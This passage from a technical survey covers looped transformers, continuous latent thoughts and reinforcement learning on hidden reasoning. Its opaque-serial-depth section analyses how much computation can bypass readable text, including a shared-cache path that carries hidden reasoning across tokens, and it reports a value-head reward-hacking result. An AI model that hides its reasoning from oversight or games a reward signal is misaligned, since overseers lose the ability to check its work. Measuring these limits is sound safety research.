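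Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of parameters as Huginn but no loop. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of GSM8K and the model without the loop solved 2.2%. But Huginn used far more computation, and they leave a comparison at equal computation to future work. Their results allow a rough one between Huginn and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, after both had trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn scored slightly higher on GSM8K (34.6% against 32.4%) and much higher on MATH (12.6% against 5.7%), but far lower on MMLU (31.4% against 59.5%). The two models trained on different data, so looping may not account for all of these differences.

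### Ouro: looping with a learned exit

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, pretrained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model runs its entire stack of layers four times. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, for an effective depth of 96, and the larger one has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, for an effective depth of 192. The team began with eight loops but reduced them to four when the training loss became unstable.

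After each loop t, a small gate computes a probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability that the model stops at exactly loop t is

p(t) = λ_t · (1 − λ_1) · … · (1 − λ_{t−1})

and the last loop receives whatever probability is left. The model adds these up and stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold q. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three loops. The stopping probabilities are then 0.10, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09, and the running totals are 0.10, 0.55, 0.91 and 1. With q = 0.5 the model stops after two loops, and with q = 0.9 after three. Raising q therefore buys more computation without retraining.

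In pretraining, the loss averages the prediction errors of all four loops, weighted by p(t), and adds a bonus for spreading p(t) across the loops. Without the bonus, the last loop would get most of the weight, so it would improve fastest and get even more weight. A later stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate, rewarding it for continuing when the next loop would noticeably reduce the error. With the trained gate, the model scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% with all four. A much simpler rule, which stops once the hidden state hardly changes, came within one or two points of the trained gate.

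The team compared Ouro with larger models from the Qwen3 family, all before fine-tuning for reasoning:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

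Ouro matches models about three times its size, which saves memory but not computation, because running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 5.6 billion once. The training data also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much of the large lead on MATH-500 comes from looping. After both families had trained on written reasoning, the larger Ouro was slightly ahead of Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench (76.4% against 75.3%) and well behind on the 2025 AIME (50.3% against 66.7%).

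### Looping at equal computation

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of looping. They trained all the models on the same 250 billion tokens, and each model ran 24 layers per token, but some had fewer distinct layers and repeated them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

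| Layers | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple synthetic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 distinct | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looped models predicted text less well and recalled fewer facts, but did better on the synthetic tasks, where the answer has to come from the prompt. *CHASE* (2026) likewise found that deeper ordinary models had the best perplexity at equal computation, while looped ones were competitive on other tests.

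Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with two controlled experiments. When small models memorised invented biographies, they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. When models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps, a model with three layers run four times got 92.2% of the longest expressions right, compared with 34.8% for a model with 12 distinct layers. Loops therefore seem to help a model combine what it knows, but not store more facts. Huginn's low MMLU score fits this account.

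Adding loops also brings diminishing returns. Saunshi and colleagues fitted accuracy as α·log(D) + β, where D is the effective depth, so each doubling of depth adds the same amount of accuracy. *Parcae* (2026) reports that the gains from extra loops at test time level off predictably, and that for a model of fixed size, the best use of a larger training budget is to increase loops and data together.

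### Adding loops to an existing model

Pretraining a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted pretrained models instead. From TinyLlama's 22 layers, they used layers 1–4 as the prelude, 11–18 as the core and 19–22 as the coda, and discarded layers 5–10. The conversion is possible because every transformer layer adds its result to the same running vector, so a block of layers can take its own output as input.

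They estimate the training cost as

(6N₁ + 2N₂) · D

where D is the number of training tokens, N₁ counts the parameters used with gradients and N₂ those used without, both including repeats. Measured in layers, an average of 32 loops gives 4 + 8 × 8 + 4 = 72 layers with gradients and 8 × 24 = 192 without, for a cost of 816 units per token. The original model costs 6 × 22 = 132. With four loops, all within the gradient limit, the cost is only 240. McLeish and colleagues therefore start with few loops and raise the average during training, which reached a given loss with less computation.

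Removing layers damages the model, so the team first trained it on 26 billion tokens of general web text and then on 26 billion that included maths. The looped TinyLlama averaged four loops during training. On the GSM8K maths test, it scored 26.5% with one loop and 51.2% with 32, while the original model scored 45.2% after the same training. The looped model has about 30% fewer parameters, but at 32 loops each token passes through 264 layers, 12 times as many as the original. The two models had similar scores on tests outside maths. The team also found that looped models did better on maths than unlooped models trained with the same amount of computation.

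### More loops than in training

The looped TinyLlama gained from running far beyond its average training depth, but Ouro got worse (per cent correct; the last two columns are for the version trained on written reasoning):

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B, OlympiadBench | Ouro 2.6B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
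| 4 (as trained) | 67.4 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

Researchers call this decline overthinking. It is mild on MMLU, where the model picks one of four options, and severe on problems with long written solutions, perhaps because small errors in each token add up. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes two older remedies: feeding the input in again on every loop and training at random depths. Huginn and the retrofitted models use both. Ouro feeds its input in once and trained mostly at a fixed four loops.

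The useful range of loop counts can be narrow. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models to combine facts without writing any steps. More loops let the models combine longer chains of facts than they had seen in training, but too many led to overthinking. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), a block trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points with six loops but failed with fewer or more.

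How well a looped model handles inputs longer than those it trained on also depends on luck. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained models to add binary numbers and tested them on longer ones. Some looped models stayed accurate at much greater lengths, while the accuracy of others with the same design collapsed soon after the lengths used in training. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about 0.1, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which all failed in much the same way.

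One cause of overthinking is that the loop doesn't detect when the problem is solved. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to carry out one step of a task per loop. The model kept 70% accuracy up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the number in its training, but it also kept looping after the last step a problem required, and an extra loop turns a right answer into a wrong one.

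*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* separates this case from others that produce the same falling curve. A model may never compute the answer, may compute it and lose it, or may hold it in a form that later loops can't use. The last case is easy to miss. One maze-solving network never lost a solution it had found, yet it solved none of 32 mazes when researchers froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer became correct, and all 32 when they froze each state four loops later. Reading a correct answer from a hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the computation at that point is complete.

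### How many written steps a loop can replace

Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought of m tokens in m loops. The theorem starts with an ordinary transformer of L layers that reads an input of fixed length n, writes m tokens and always picks the most probable one. The looped version needs:

- L layers plus a constant number of extra ones;
- a slightly wider embedding, with the extra width growing as log(n + m);
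- a constant number of extra attention heads;
- m dummy tokens after the input.

Each loop performs the computation of one forward pass of the original model. The extra layers compute which token the original model would have picked, and attention copies that token's embedding into the next dummy position. A counter at every position ensures that only the right positions change. In the car problem, successive loops would fill the dummy positions with "d", "/", "60" and so on, without outputting any tokens.

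Looping in this way has no advantage over writing out the tokens, since it takes one loop per token. Each loop also processes the entire text, whereas ordinary generation processes only the newest token at each step. Huginn's 32 loops would cover a typical 25-token solution from GSM8K-Aug, but a chain of 10,000 tokens would take 10,000 loops. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and neither Huginn nor Ouro adds dummy tokens.

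Some problems need far fewer loops than written steps. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a single layer can combine n permutations in about log₂ n loops, by combining neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on. For 1,000 permutations, that takes 10 loops instead of 999 sequential steps. Working in parallel shortens the car problem less, because most of its lines depend on the one before.

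### Loops and continuous thoughts

Looped models and Coconut both feed hidden states back for more processing, but at different times. A looped model does this before every token, including easy ones, unless an exit rule stops it early. Coconut does it in a block between the question and the answer, and each thought adds a position that later tokens can attend to.

Looping is easier to train than continuous thoughts. When the training text is known, each loop can process all positions in parallel, and only the loops have to run in order. Continuous thoughts have to run one after another, and the usual methods for training them also require written solutions. But pretraining with loops multiplies the compute needed for every token in the data, whereas Coconut's thoughts add training compute only during fine-tuning.

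Suppose an ordinary 80-layer model takes six continuous thoughts and then writes 100 tokens. It runs 106 × 80 = 8,480 layers, not counting the markers. Now suppose a looped model has 10 input layers, a 20-layer core that runs four times, and 10 output layers. It runs 100 layers per token, or 10,000 for the same answer. The looped model does more computation in total, but spreads it over the 100 visible tokens.

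### Measuring the hidden chain

Opaque serial depth captures this difference. It is the longest chain of sequential computation that a model can do without passing through readable text. For the two models above, counted in layers:

| Model | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, writing text | 80 | 80 |
| 80 layers, six continuous thoughts before the answer | 7 × 80 | 560 |
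| 10 input layers, 20-layer core run four times, 10 output layers | 10 + 4 × 20 + 10 | 100 |

The second row has a factor of seven because six passes produce the thoughts and then one more produces a word. In the other rows, the count restarts at each written token, so a longer chain of thought doesn't increase it.

The number of layers is only a rough measure of a model's depth, since a layer can contain more or less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the model down into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path. Adding up n numbers, for example, takes log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added in parallel. The true depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. That circuit is very hard to find, so they calculate an upper limit on the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this limit ranges from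 4,490 to 11,662.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule that developers can apply before training. An output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand, if its possible values are still essentially the original tokens, and if nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data. Training must also not send gradients back through it. Continuous thoughts, soft tokens and abstract tokens all fail this test, so each of them adds another full pass to the depth. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives the approximation

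layers · (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is the size of a hidden state, length is the number of tokens in the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, according to Redwood, and depth has grown slowly. Doubling it by looping would match years of that growth.

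*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, has 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the information it passes between denoising steps counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable. Redwood's rule counts it as unreadable. The same rule counts a written chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, because legibility can't be known in advance. Opaque serial depth therefore measures how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, and a model may use much less.

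### When loops share stored states

The figure of 100 for the looped model is based on each loop having its own place in the cache. Loop 1 of a new token then reads what loop 1 stored for earlier tokens, loop 2 reads what loop 2 stored, and so on. Information can move to later tokens and later loops, but only a written token can bring it back to an earlier loop.

Storing each loop's states separately takes a lot of memory, so developers look for ways for loops to share it. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of storage slots. With 16 slots, for example, loop 17 overwrote what loop 1 had stored. This didn't hurt performance. Zhu and colleagues kept only the states from Ouro's last loop while it generated text. This cut the memory to a quarter and left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 78.9%, whereas keeping only the first loop's states reduced it to 18.7%.

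Either scheme lets the first loop of a new token read a state from a late loop of the previous token. The hidden chain can then continue from token to token. In the example with a 20-layer core, suppose all four loops share one place per layer, as in the shared cache that *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes. A path can leave one token in loop 4, enter the next token at the same layer in loop 1, and run through three more loops before moving on. Each further token adds 3 × 20 = 60 layers, so the depth after n tokens is

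100 + 60 · (n − 1)

For 1,000 tokens, that is 60,040. The model still has to write tokens to extend the chain, but their content could be irrelevant to the chain.

Other forms of sharing don't have this effect. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes one version of a design called MoR that reuses the first loop's states in later loops. In that version, information still moves only from earlier loops to later ones.

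A long path also doesn't prove that a model reasons along it. Ouro was trained without the shared cache, so it wasn't trained to carry a calculation from token to token this way, and the unchanged GSM8K score shows only that sharing the cache didn't lower it. Training a model to use the path would be slow, because each token's first loop would have to wait for the previous token's last loop, and the parallel training that makes looping attractive would be lost. Even so, if the cache allows such a path, a limit on loops per token doesn't limit the hidden chain over a whole answer. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's would therefore be less reassuring if it covered only a single token.

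## Improving latent reasoning with reinforcement learning

*Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) argues that a model that learns continuous thoughts from written solutions may overfit to the particular correct solutions in its training data. Reinforcement learning requires only a check on the final answer, so it could in principle find thoughts that no written solution suggests. Results so far are mixed, and several of the gains come at least partly from the text around the thoughts.

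### Why a fixed thought gives nothing to reward

GRPO is a policy gradient method. A policy is a model's rule for choosing an action, which in ordinary text generation means choosing a token. For each action, training moves the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log π(action | context)

where π is the probability the model gave the action, A is the advantage, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

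Coconut computes its thoughts without any random choice. For any given weights, the same question always produces the same thoughts, so their probability is always 1, and the logarithm of that probability and its gradient are always 0. If the model makes eight attempts at the car problem, all eight contain the same thoughts and only the sampled answers can differ, so we can't tell from the rewards whether a different thought would have worked better.

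*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) notes that developers could instead backpropagate from the answer through every thought, but the memory this requires limits the number of thoughts. The gradients also describe only the effects of small changes to the thoughts the model already produces.

### Making a thought random

The usual repair is to add random noise to each thought during training. If z is the thought the model computed, the next input becomes

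ẑ = z + σ·ε

where ε is drawn from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. Each noisy thought now has a probability density, whose logarithm is

log π(ẑ) = −‖ẑ − z‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Multiplied by the advantage, the gradient with respect to z is A·(ẑ − z)/σ².

Suppose a thought is a single number with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model samples 0.3. If the answer has an advantage of +1, the gradient on the mean is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.01 = +10. With a step size of 0.001, the mean moves to 0.21, closer to the sampled thought. With an advantage of −1, it moves to 0.19.

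GRPO also compares the action's new probability with its old one to limit the size of each update. After the mean moves to 0.21, the density at 0.3 is about 1.10 (e^0.095) times its old value. In a real model, these ratios multiply across thousands of dimensions. If the mean shifts by just 1% of σ in each of 4,096 dimensions, the overall ratio typically falls between about 0.4 and 1.6, while GRPO usually caps changes at about 20%.

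The noise should be small enough that the model can still interpret the sampled thoughts, but not so small that thoughts that hardly differ produce large gradients. A sample one standard deviation (σ) from the mean gives a gradient of 1/σ, so the gradient grows as the noise shrinks.

### Noise on soft tokens

Butt and colleagues apply this repair to soft tokens. The next input is the averaged embedding plus Gaussian noise about a third the size of a typical token embedding. They also try "fuzzy" tokens, where the average is almost entirely one word's embedding before the noise is added. The model makes 32 attempts at each question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. The reward is 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

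The method needs no written solutions and can train models to reason in chains of hundreds of soft tokens. The team trained two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on maths problems from GSM8K, MATH or DeepScaleR. With one attempt per question, the models did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens. They did better on average on pass@32, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. Training on soft tokens also did less damage to the models' predictions on tests outside maths.

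However, the best results came from training with soft or fuzzy tokens and then using ordinary tokens at test time. Soft tokens at test time did not help a model trained with ordinary tokens. In these experiments, then, noisy embeddings were mainly useful for training a model to reason better in text.

### Noise on the choice of words

*SofT-GRPO* adds noise to the token probabilities instead of the embedding. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) uses the same objective, with a small set of learned entries in place of the vocabulary, and sets out the procedure:

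1. During an attempt, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each log-probability. A softmax turns the results into weights, and the weighted average of the embeddings becomes the next input. The program stores both the noisy values and the average.
2. During the update, it feeds the stored averages back to the model, so that the context is the same as before, and recomputes the probabilities with the current weights.
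3. It calculates how probable the stored noisy values are under the new and the old probabilities. GRPO uses this ratio just as it would for a word.

At the fork in the car problem, the model gives "Let" a probability of 0.6 and "Average" 0.4. If the Gumbel noise is −0.2 for "Let" and +0.9 for "Average", the weights (at a temperature of 1) become 0.33 and 0.67. For noise n, the gradient with respect to a token's log-probability is 1 − e^(−n), or −0.22 for "Let" and +0.59 for "Average". Training therefore shifts probability towards "Average" if this attempt has a positive advantage. Unlike Gaussian noise, Gumbel noise changes only the weights in the average, so the input stays within the region that word embeddings span.

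Hybrid reasoning policy optimization (HRPO), by Yue and colleagues, keeps the sampled token and uses a learned gate to mix its embedding with information from the hidden state. Because HRPO still samples a token, GRPO can use that token's ordinary probability.

| Method | Source of randomness | Next input | What GRPO makes more or less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | noise on the embedding | soft token plus noise | the noisy embedding |
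| Gumbel noise | noise on the log-probabilities | reweighted soft token | the noisy log-probabilities |
| HRPO | sampling a token | token embedding mixed with hidden state | the token |

With HRPO, a reward can influence the hidden part of the input only through its effect on the probabilities of later tokens.

### A smoother space to explore

Adding noise to latent thoughts helps reinforcement learning only if nearby thoughts lead to sensible alternatives. When Zheng and Lee applied GRPO with Gaussian noise to a model trained with Coconut, accuracy improved considerably at suitable noise levels. A model trained with SIM-CoT, which teaches each thought to encode a particular written step, started with higher accuracy but showed no stable gain. GRPO helped again when Zheng and Lee trained a model with Coconut and then SIM-CoT. They suggest that SIM-CoT concentrates the thoughts into such narrow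 regions that noise no longer turns one useful thought into another. If so, supervision that makes thoughts more accurate could also make them harder to improve with reinforcement learning.

ATP-Latent trains the thoughts as a variational autoencoder. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each thought and samples the thought from that distribution, while a separate decoder learns to write out the matching step. A small network learns when to stop, so easy problems need fewer thoughts than hard ones.

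In the reinforcement stage, the model receives one reward for a correct answer and another for coherence, or how consistent its decoded thoughts are with one another. In the car problem, a thought that decodes to "4 − 0.5 = 3.5" is consistent with a later one that uses 3.5. The coherence reward provides some guidance even when every answer is wrong, but a decoder that writes plausible steps from vague vectors could make poor thoughts look coherent. On four sets of numerical problems, ATP-Latent with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved accuracy by 4.1% over earlier methods and used 3.3% fewer tokens.

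### Separating a good thought from a lucky answer

Even a randomly sampled latent thought is hard to grade from one answer, because the model can make an error in the final calculation after a good thought or guess correctly after a poor one. In *Latent Thought Credit*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the context after each thought, sample several answers from it, and use their average reward to estimate how good the thought is.

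Suppose one thought leads to a correct answer 75% of the time and another does so 25% of the time. If we sample one answer from each, the better thought gets the higher reward in only 56% of cases, and most of the rest are ties. If we sample four answers from each, it gets the higher reward 89% of the time.

The standard setting is two thoughts with four answers each. Take these rewards:

| | Answer rewards | Average | Advantage of the thought |
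|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +1 |
| Thought 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Each answer also gets its own advantage, computed over all eight answers, which here is +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Training therefore discourages the one wrong answer after thought 1 but still encourages the thought. Ordinary GRPO would have given both the thought and the answer in that attempt an advantage of −1. With only two thoughts, however, the size of the thoughts' advantages is the same whether the thoughts differ by one correct answer or by four.

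The method uses Gumbel noise to vary the thoughts and a matching loss to pull the model's noise-free mixtures towards the sampled thoughts, with more weight on the better ones. In the example, the better thought has a weight of 0.88 and the worse one 0.12, so the loss also pulls the mixtures slightly towards the worse thought.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with their method and compared it with GRPO, HRPO and GRPO-MA. Like their method, GRPO-MA samples several answers per thought, but it writes its thoughts in words. The table shows average accuracy over a set of maths word problems, a set of competition maths problems, a 500-problem subset of the competition set, and two multiple-choice science tests. The last column leaves out ARC-Challenge, one of the science tests.

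| Method | 3B model | 7B model | 7B model without ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| GRPO-MA | 68.6 | 71.6 | 70.6 |
| HRPO | 69.3 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Latent Thought Credit | 70.2 | 75.3 | 73.5 |

Most of HRPO's and Latent Thought Credit's leads over GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model come from ARC-Challenge, where GRPO scored 61.1%, compared with 81.8% on the 3-billion-parameter model. Something probably went wrong in the 7-billion-parameter run. Without ARC-Challenge, HRPO's lead shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.3, and Latent Thought Credit's from 6.8 to 3.2.

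On the smaller model, removing Gumbel noise lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. Removing the matching loss lowered it to 81.4% on GSM8K and 57.2% on MATH, slightly below plain GRPO on both. Policy gradients on latent thoughts were therefore not enough to beat written reasoning in this setup, even with better credit assignment.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how they divided eight attempts per question. Two thoughts with four answers each reached 84.5% on GSM8K, while four thoughts with two answers each reached 82.5%. With 16 attempts, four thoughts with four answers each did best, at 85.2%. These are the highest scores during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

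### Keeping several good trajectories

Policy gradients favour whatever earns the most reward, so a model that finds one successful line of thought may stop exploring others. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang et al., 2026) instead trains a model to sample each sequence of thoughts with a probability proportional to its reward, so it should sample two sequences with the same reward equally often.

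Each thought comes from a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread, and after each thought the model has some probability of stopping. The reward for a sequence of T thoughts is

R = (c + q)·e^(−λT)

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, q is the typical probability the model gives to each token of the right answer, and λ is the price of a thought. A longer sequence therefore has to produce better answers to earn the same reward.

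The training method, a generative flow network or GFlowNet, treats probability like water running through a branching channel. Each state has a flow F, equal to the reward for stopping there divided by the probability of stopping there. For any step from one state to the next, the flows should balance:

F(before) · P(step) = F(after)

Suppose the model can stop immediately for a reward of 0.2, produce thought A and then stop for 0.6, or produce thought B and then stop for 1.2. It should choose these options in proportion to their rewards, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The flow at the start is the reward for stopping there divided by the probability of stopping, 0.2/0.1 = 2. Multiplying this flow by the probability of B gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which matches B's reward. If the model chose B only 30% of the time, the product would be 0.6, half the reward. The loss is the square of the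 logarithm of this ratio, here (log 0.5)² = 0.48, and reducing it makes B more probable. Real thoughts are continuous, so probability densities replace these probabilities.

Because a model can stop and answer after any thought, the method assigns a reward to every partial sequence as well as the complete one. It also gives more weight to parts of a sequence where the model is uncertain. Early in training, the method still uses written solutions, where available, to keep the thoughts close to meaningful regions.

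After fine-tuning, Latent Thought Flow improved accuracy by an average of 12.9% and shortened reasoning by 34.5% compared with two strong latent methods, CoLaR and ReGuLaR. When the models transferred to new tasks, it improved accuracy by 6.0% and shortened reasoning by 19.9%.

A model that samples sequences in proportion to their reward can often choose poor ones if they are numerous. Suppose two correct sequences earn 1.8 each and 20 wrong ones earn 0.2 each. The model would then choose a correct sequence only 47% of the time, whereas a model that maximised reward would always choose one.

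### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

An agent that searches the web or runs programs has to write its requests in text, so it can't reason only in vectors. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, built a model called HybridAgent that switches between the two. It writes ordinary tokens until it samples a marker that opens latent mode. From then on, a small network called HybridLink converts each top-layer hidden state h into the next input:

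R(h) = h + W₂·φ(W₁·h)

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and φ is a simple nonlinear function. Coconut feeds h back unchanged, whereas HybridLink learns to make it more like the embeddings a model expects as input. Latent mode ends when the token embedding closest to R(h) is that of the closing marker. The model keeps its cached states after each tool call, because it couldn't reconstruct its latent thoughts from the text.

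The training data came from 54,000 written solutions with tool calls. Other language models judged which steps could become latent, and the team also measured the base model's uncertainty at each step. Steps with low uncertainty became latent, while tool calls and steps with high uncertainty stayed in text. Another model then checked whether a reader could still follow the agent's decisions, and restored steps to text where necessary. DyLaR, by contrast, takes latent steps when the model is uncertain.

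Supervised training has three stages:

1. The model learns from ordinary text where to place the two markers.
2. With the rest of the model frozen, HybridLink learns to turn each hidden state in a latent passage into the embedding of the next token in the original solution.
3. The model reads each solution twice. The first reading records HybridLink's outputs, and the second uses them in place of the original embeddings in latent passages, while training adjusts both the model and HybridLink.

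The third stage prepares the model to work from its own imperfect latent thoughts, since errors would otherwise build up over a long latent passage. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 62.4% after the first stage, 73.8% after the second and 84.2% after the third, compared with 83.8% for fine-tuning on text.

### What reinforcement learning changes in HybridAgent

HybridAgent adds no noise to its latent thoughts, so they differ between attempts only because the text before them differs. The program records the latent inputs during each attempt, then replays them as constants during the update and calculates probability ratios only for the text tokens the model sampled. Training rewards correct answers, correct formatting and the use of both tools, Python and search.

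Zou, Qi and colleagues prove that this update matches the policy gradient for the whole recorded sequence. The proof treats the recorded thoughts as fixed, although the updated model would compute slightly different ones. Training can therefore teach the model when to enter latent mode and how to use its thoughts, but it never compares different thoughts in the same context. Over the course of training, the 14-billion-parameter model spent more of its steps in latent mode and called tools more often.

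The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model. ARPO is a reinforcement learning method for agents that use tools. GAIA and WebWalker test search and other tool use, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GAIA | WebWalker | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 13.1 | 51.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, text only | 36.3 | 82.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 7.8 |
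| ARPO, text only | 37.1 | 82.8 | 38.8 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| HybridAgent | 39.2 | 84.6 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 14.4 |

The maths scores have a confidence interval of about ±3.8 points, so HybridAgent's lead over ARPO there could be due to chance. Its leads on the agent tests are well outside those tests' interval of ±1.7 points. On GAIA, though, removing the reward for using both tools lowered its score to 38.8%, level with ARPO.

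Compared with agents that reason only in text, HybridAgent wrote 2.2 to 3.1 times fewer text tokens, took 35% to 54% fewer steps in total and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times faster. The estimated cost of a million questions fell by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7:

| Base model | Text agent | HybridAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $359 | $98 |
| Qwen3-8B | $439 | $121 |
| Qwen3-14B | $470 | $176 |

The estimates assume $2.50 per hour for an H100 processor working at 10% of its peak speed. They leave out tool calls, reading the prompt and the extra attention computation for long contexts. They also count each latent step as a full forward pass, so the cost should fall by about the same percentage as the number of steps. For the smallest model, however, steps fell by 35% and estimated computation by 73%. The two averages may come from different sets of questions, but the reduction in steps is the safer guide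 to the savings.

A latent step takes almost as much compute as a written one, and supervised training used one latent step for each original token. The compute savings must therefore come mainly from shorter reasoning. A comparison with a text agent trained to reason as briefly would show how much latent mode contributes to these savings.

The latent thoughts also stay close to words. When the team replaced each one with the nearest token embedding, the largest model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%, about the same as the 87.4% for text-only GRPO. When they blocked latent mode, accuracy fell to 78.8%. The model has come to depend on latent mode, but ordinary tokens could represent most of the information it uses there.

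### Coconut-style models that did not improve

*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (Özeren and Assenmacher, 2026) applied GRPO to two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one that wrote out its reasoning and one trained with Coconut's curriculum on solutions in full sentences. The Coconut version's latent thoughts had no added noise, and GRPO scored only the text after them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and, for GSM8K, with the best of four.

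| Model | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 4 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 62.6 | 76.0 | 22.0 |
| Written reasoning and GRPO | 72.6 | 82.5 | 38.7 |
| Coconut | 22.6 | 29.9 | 8.5 |
| Coconut and GRPO | 21.8 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Coconut and Latent RL | 22.7 | 30.1 | 8.4 |

The Coconut model had no intermediate tokens for GRPO to make more probable, and its fixed number of thoughts kept GRPO from lengthening its reasoning. Increasing that number didn't improve accuracy, which stayed level from 2 to 16 thoughts and collapsed at 64.

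The comparison isn't entirely even, because the Coconut run had a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.64, and the run with written reasoning had none. The Coconut model was also so weak that many groups of eight attempts must have contained no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Still, Zheng and Lee's gains from adding noise to Coconut suggest that lack of exploration was a large part of the problem.

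Özeren and Assenmacher designed Latent RL to train the thoughts directly. It adds a value head, a small layer that predicts from each thought whether the answer will be correct, and trains the model to produce thoughts with higher predictions. Training was unstable when the value head kept learning alongside the model. After they froze it, the loss fell smoothly but accuracy didn't rise. The model had learned to produce thoughts that the value head scored highly, a form of reward hacking.

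### Rewarding every loop

Looped models sample ordinary tokens, so they have the probabilities that reinforcement learning uses. Even so, *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) reports that Ouro's developers got no significant gains from reinforcement learning beyond those from fine-tuning. LSRL, an earlier method for Huginn, decoded the state after each loop into text, which GPT-4.1 nano graded. LSRL improved results on GSM8K by 4.27%, but the decoding and grading make training expensive.

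Williams and Tureci argue that GRPO rewards only the prediction after the last loop, so the signal has to pass back through all the later loops to reach the early ones. Ouro can produce a prediction after every loop, and their method, RLTT, rewards all of them:

A · Σ_t ω_t · ∇ log P_t(token)

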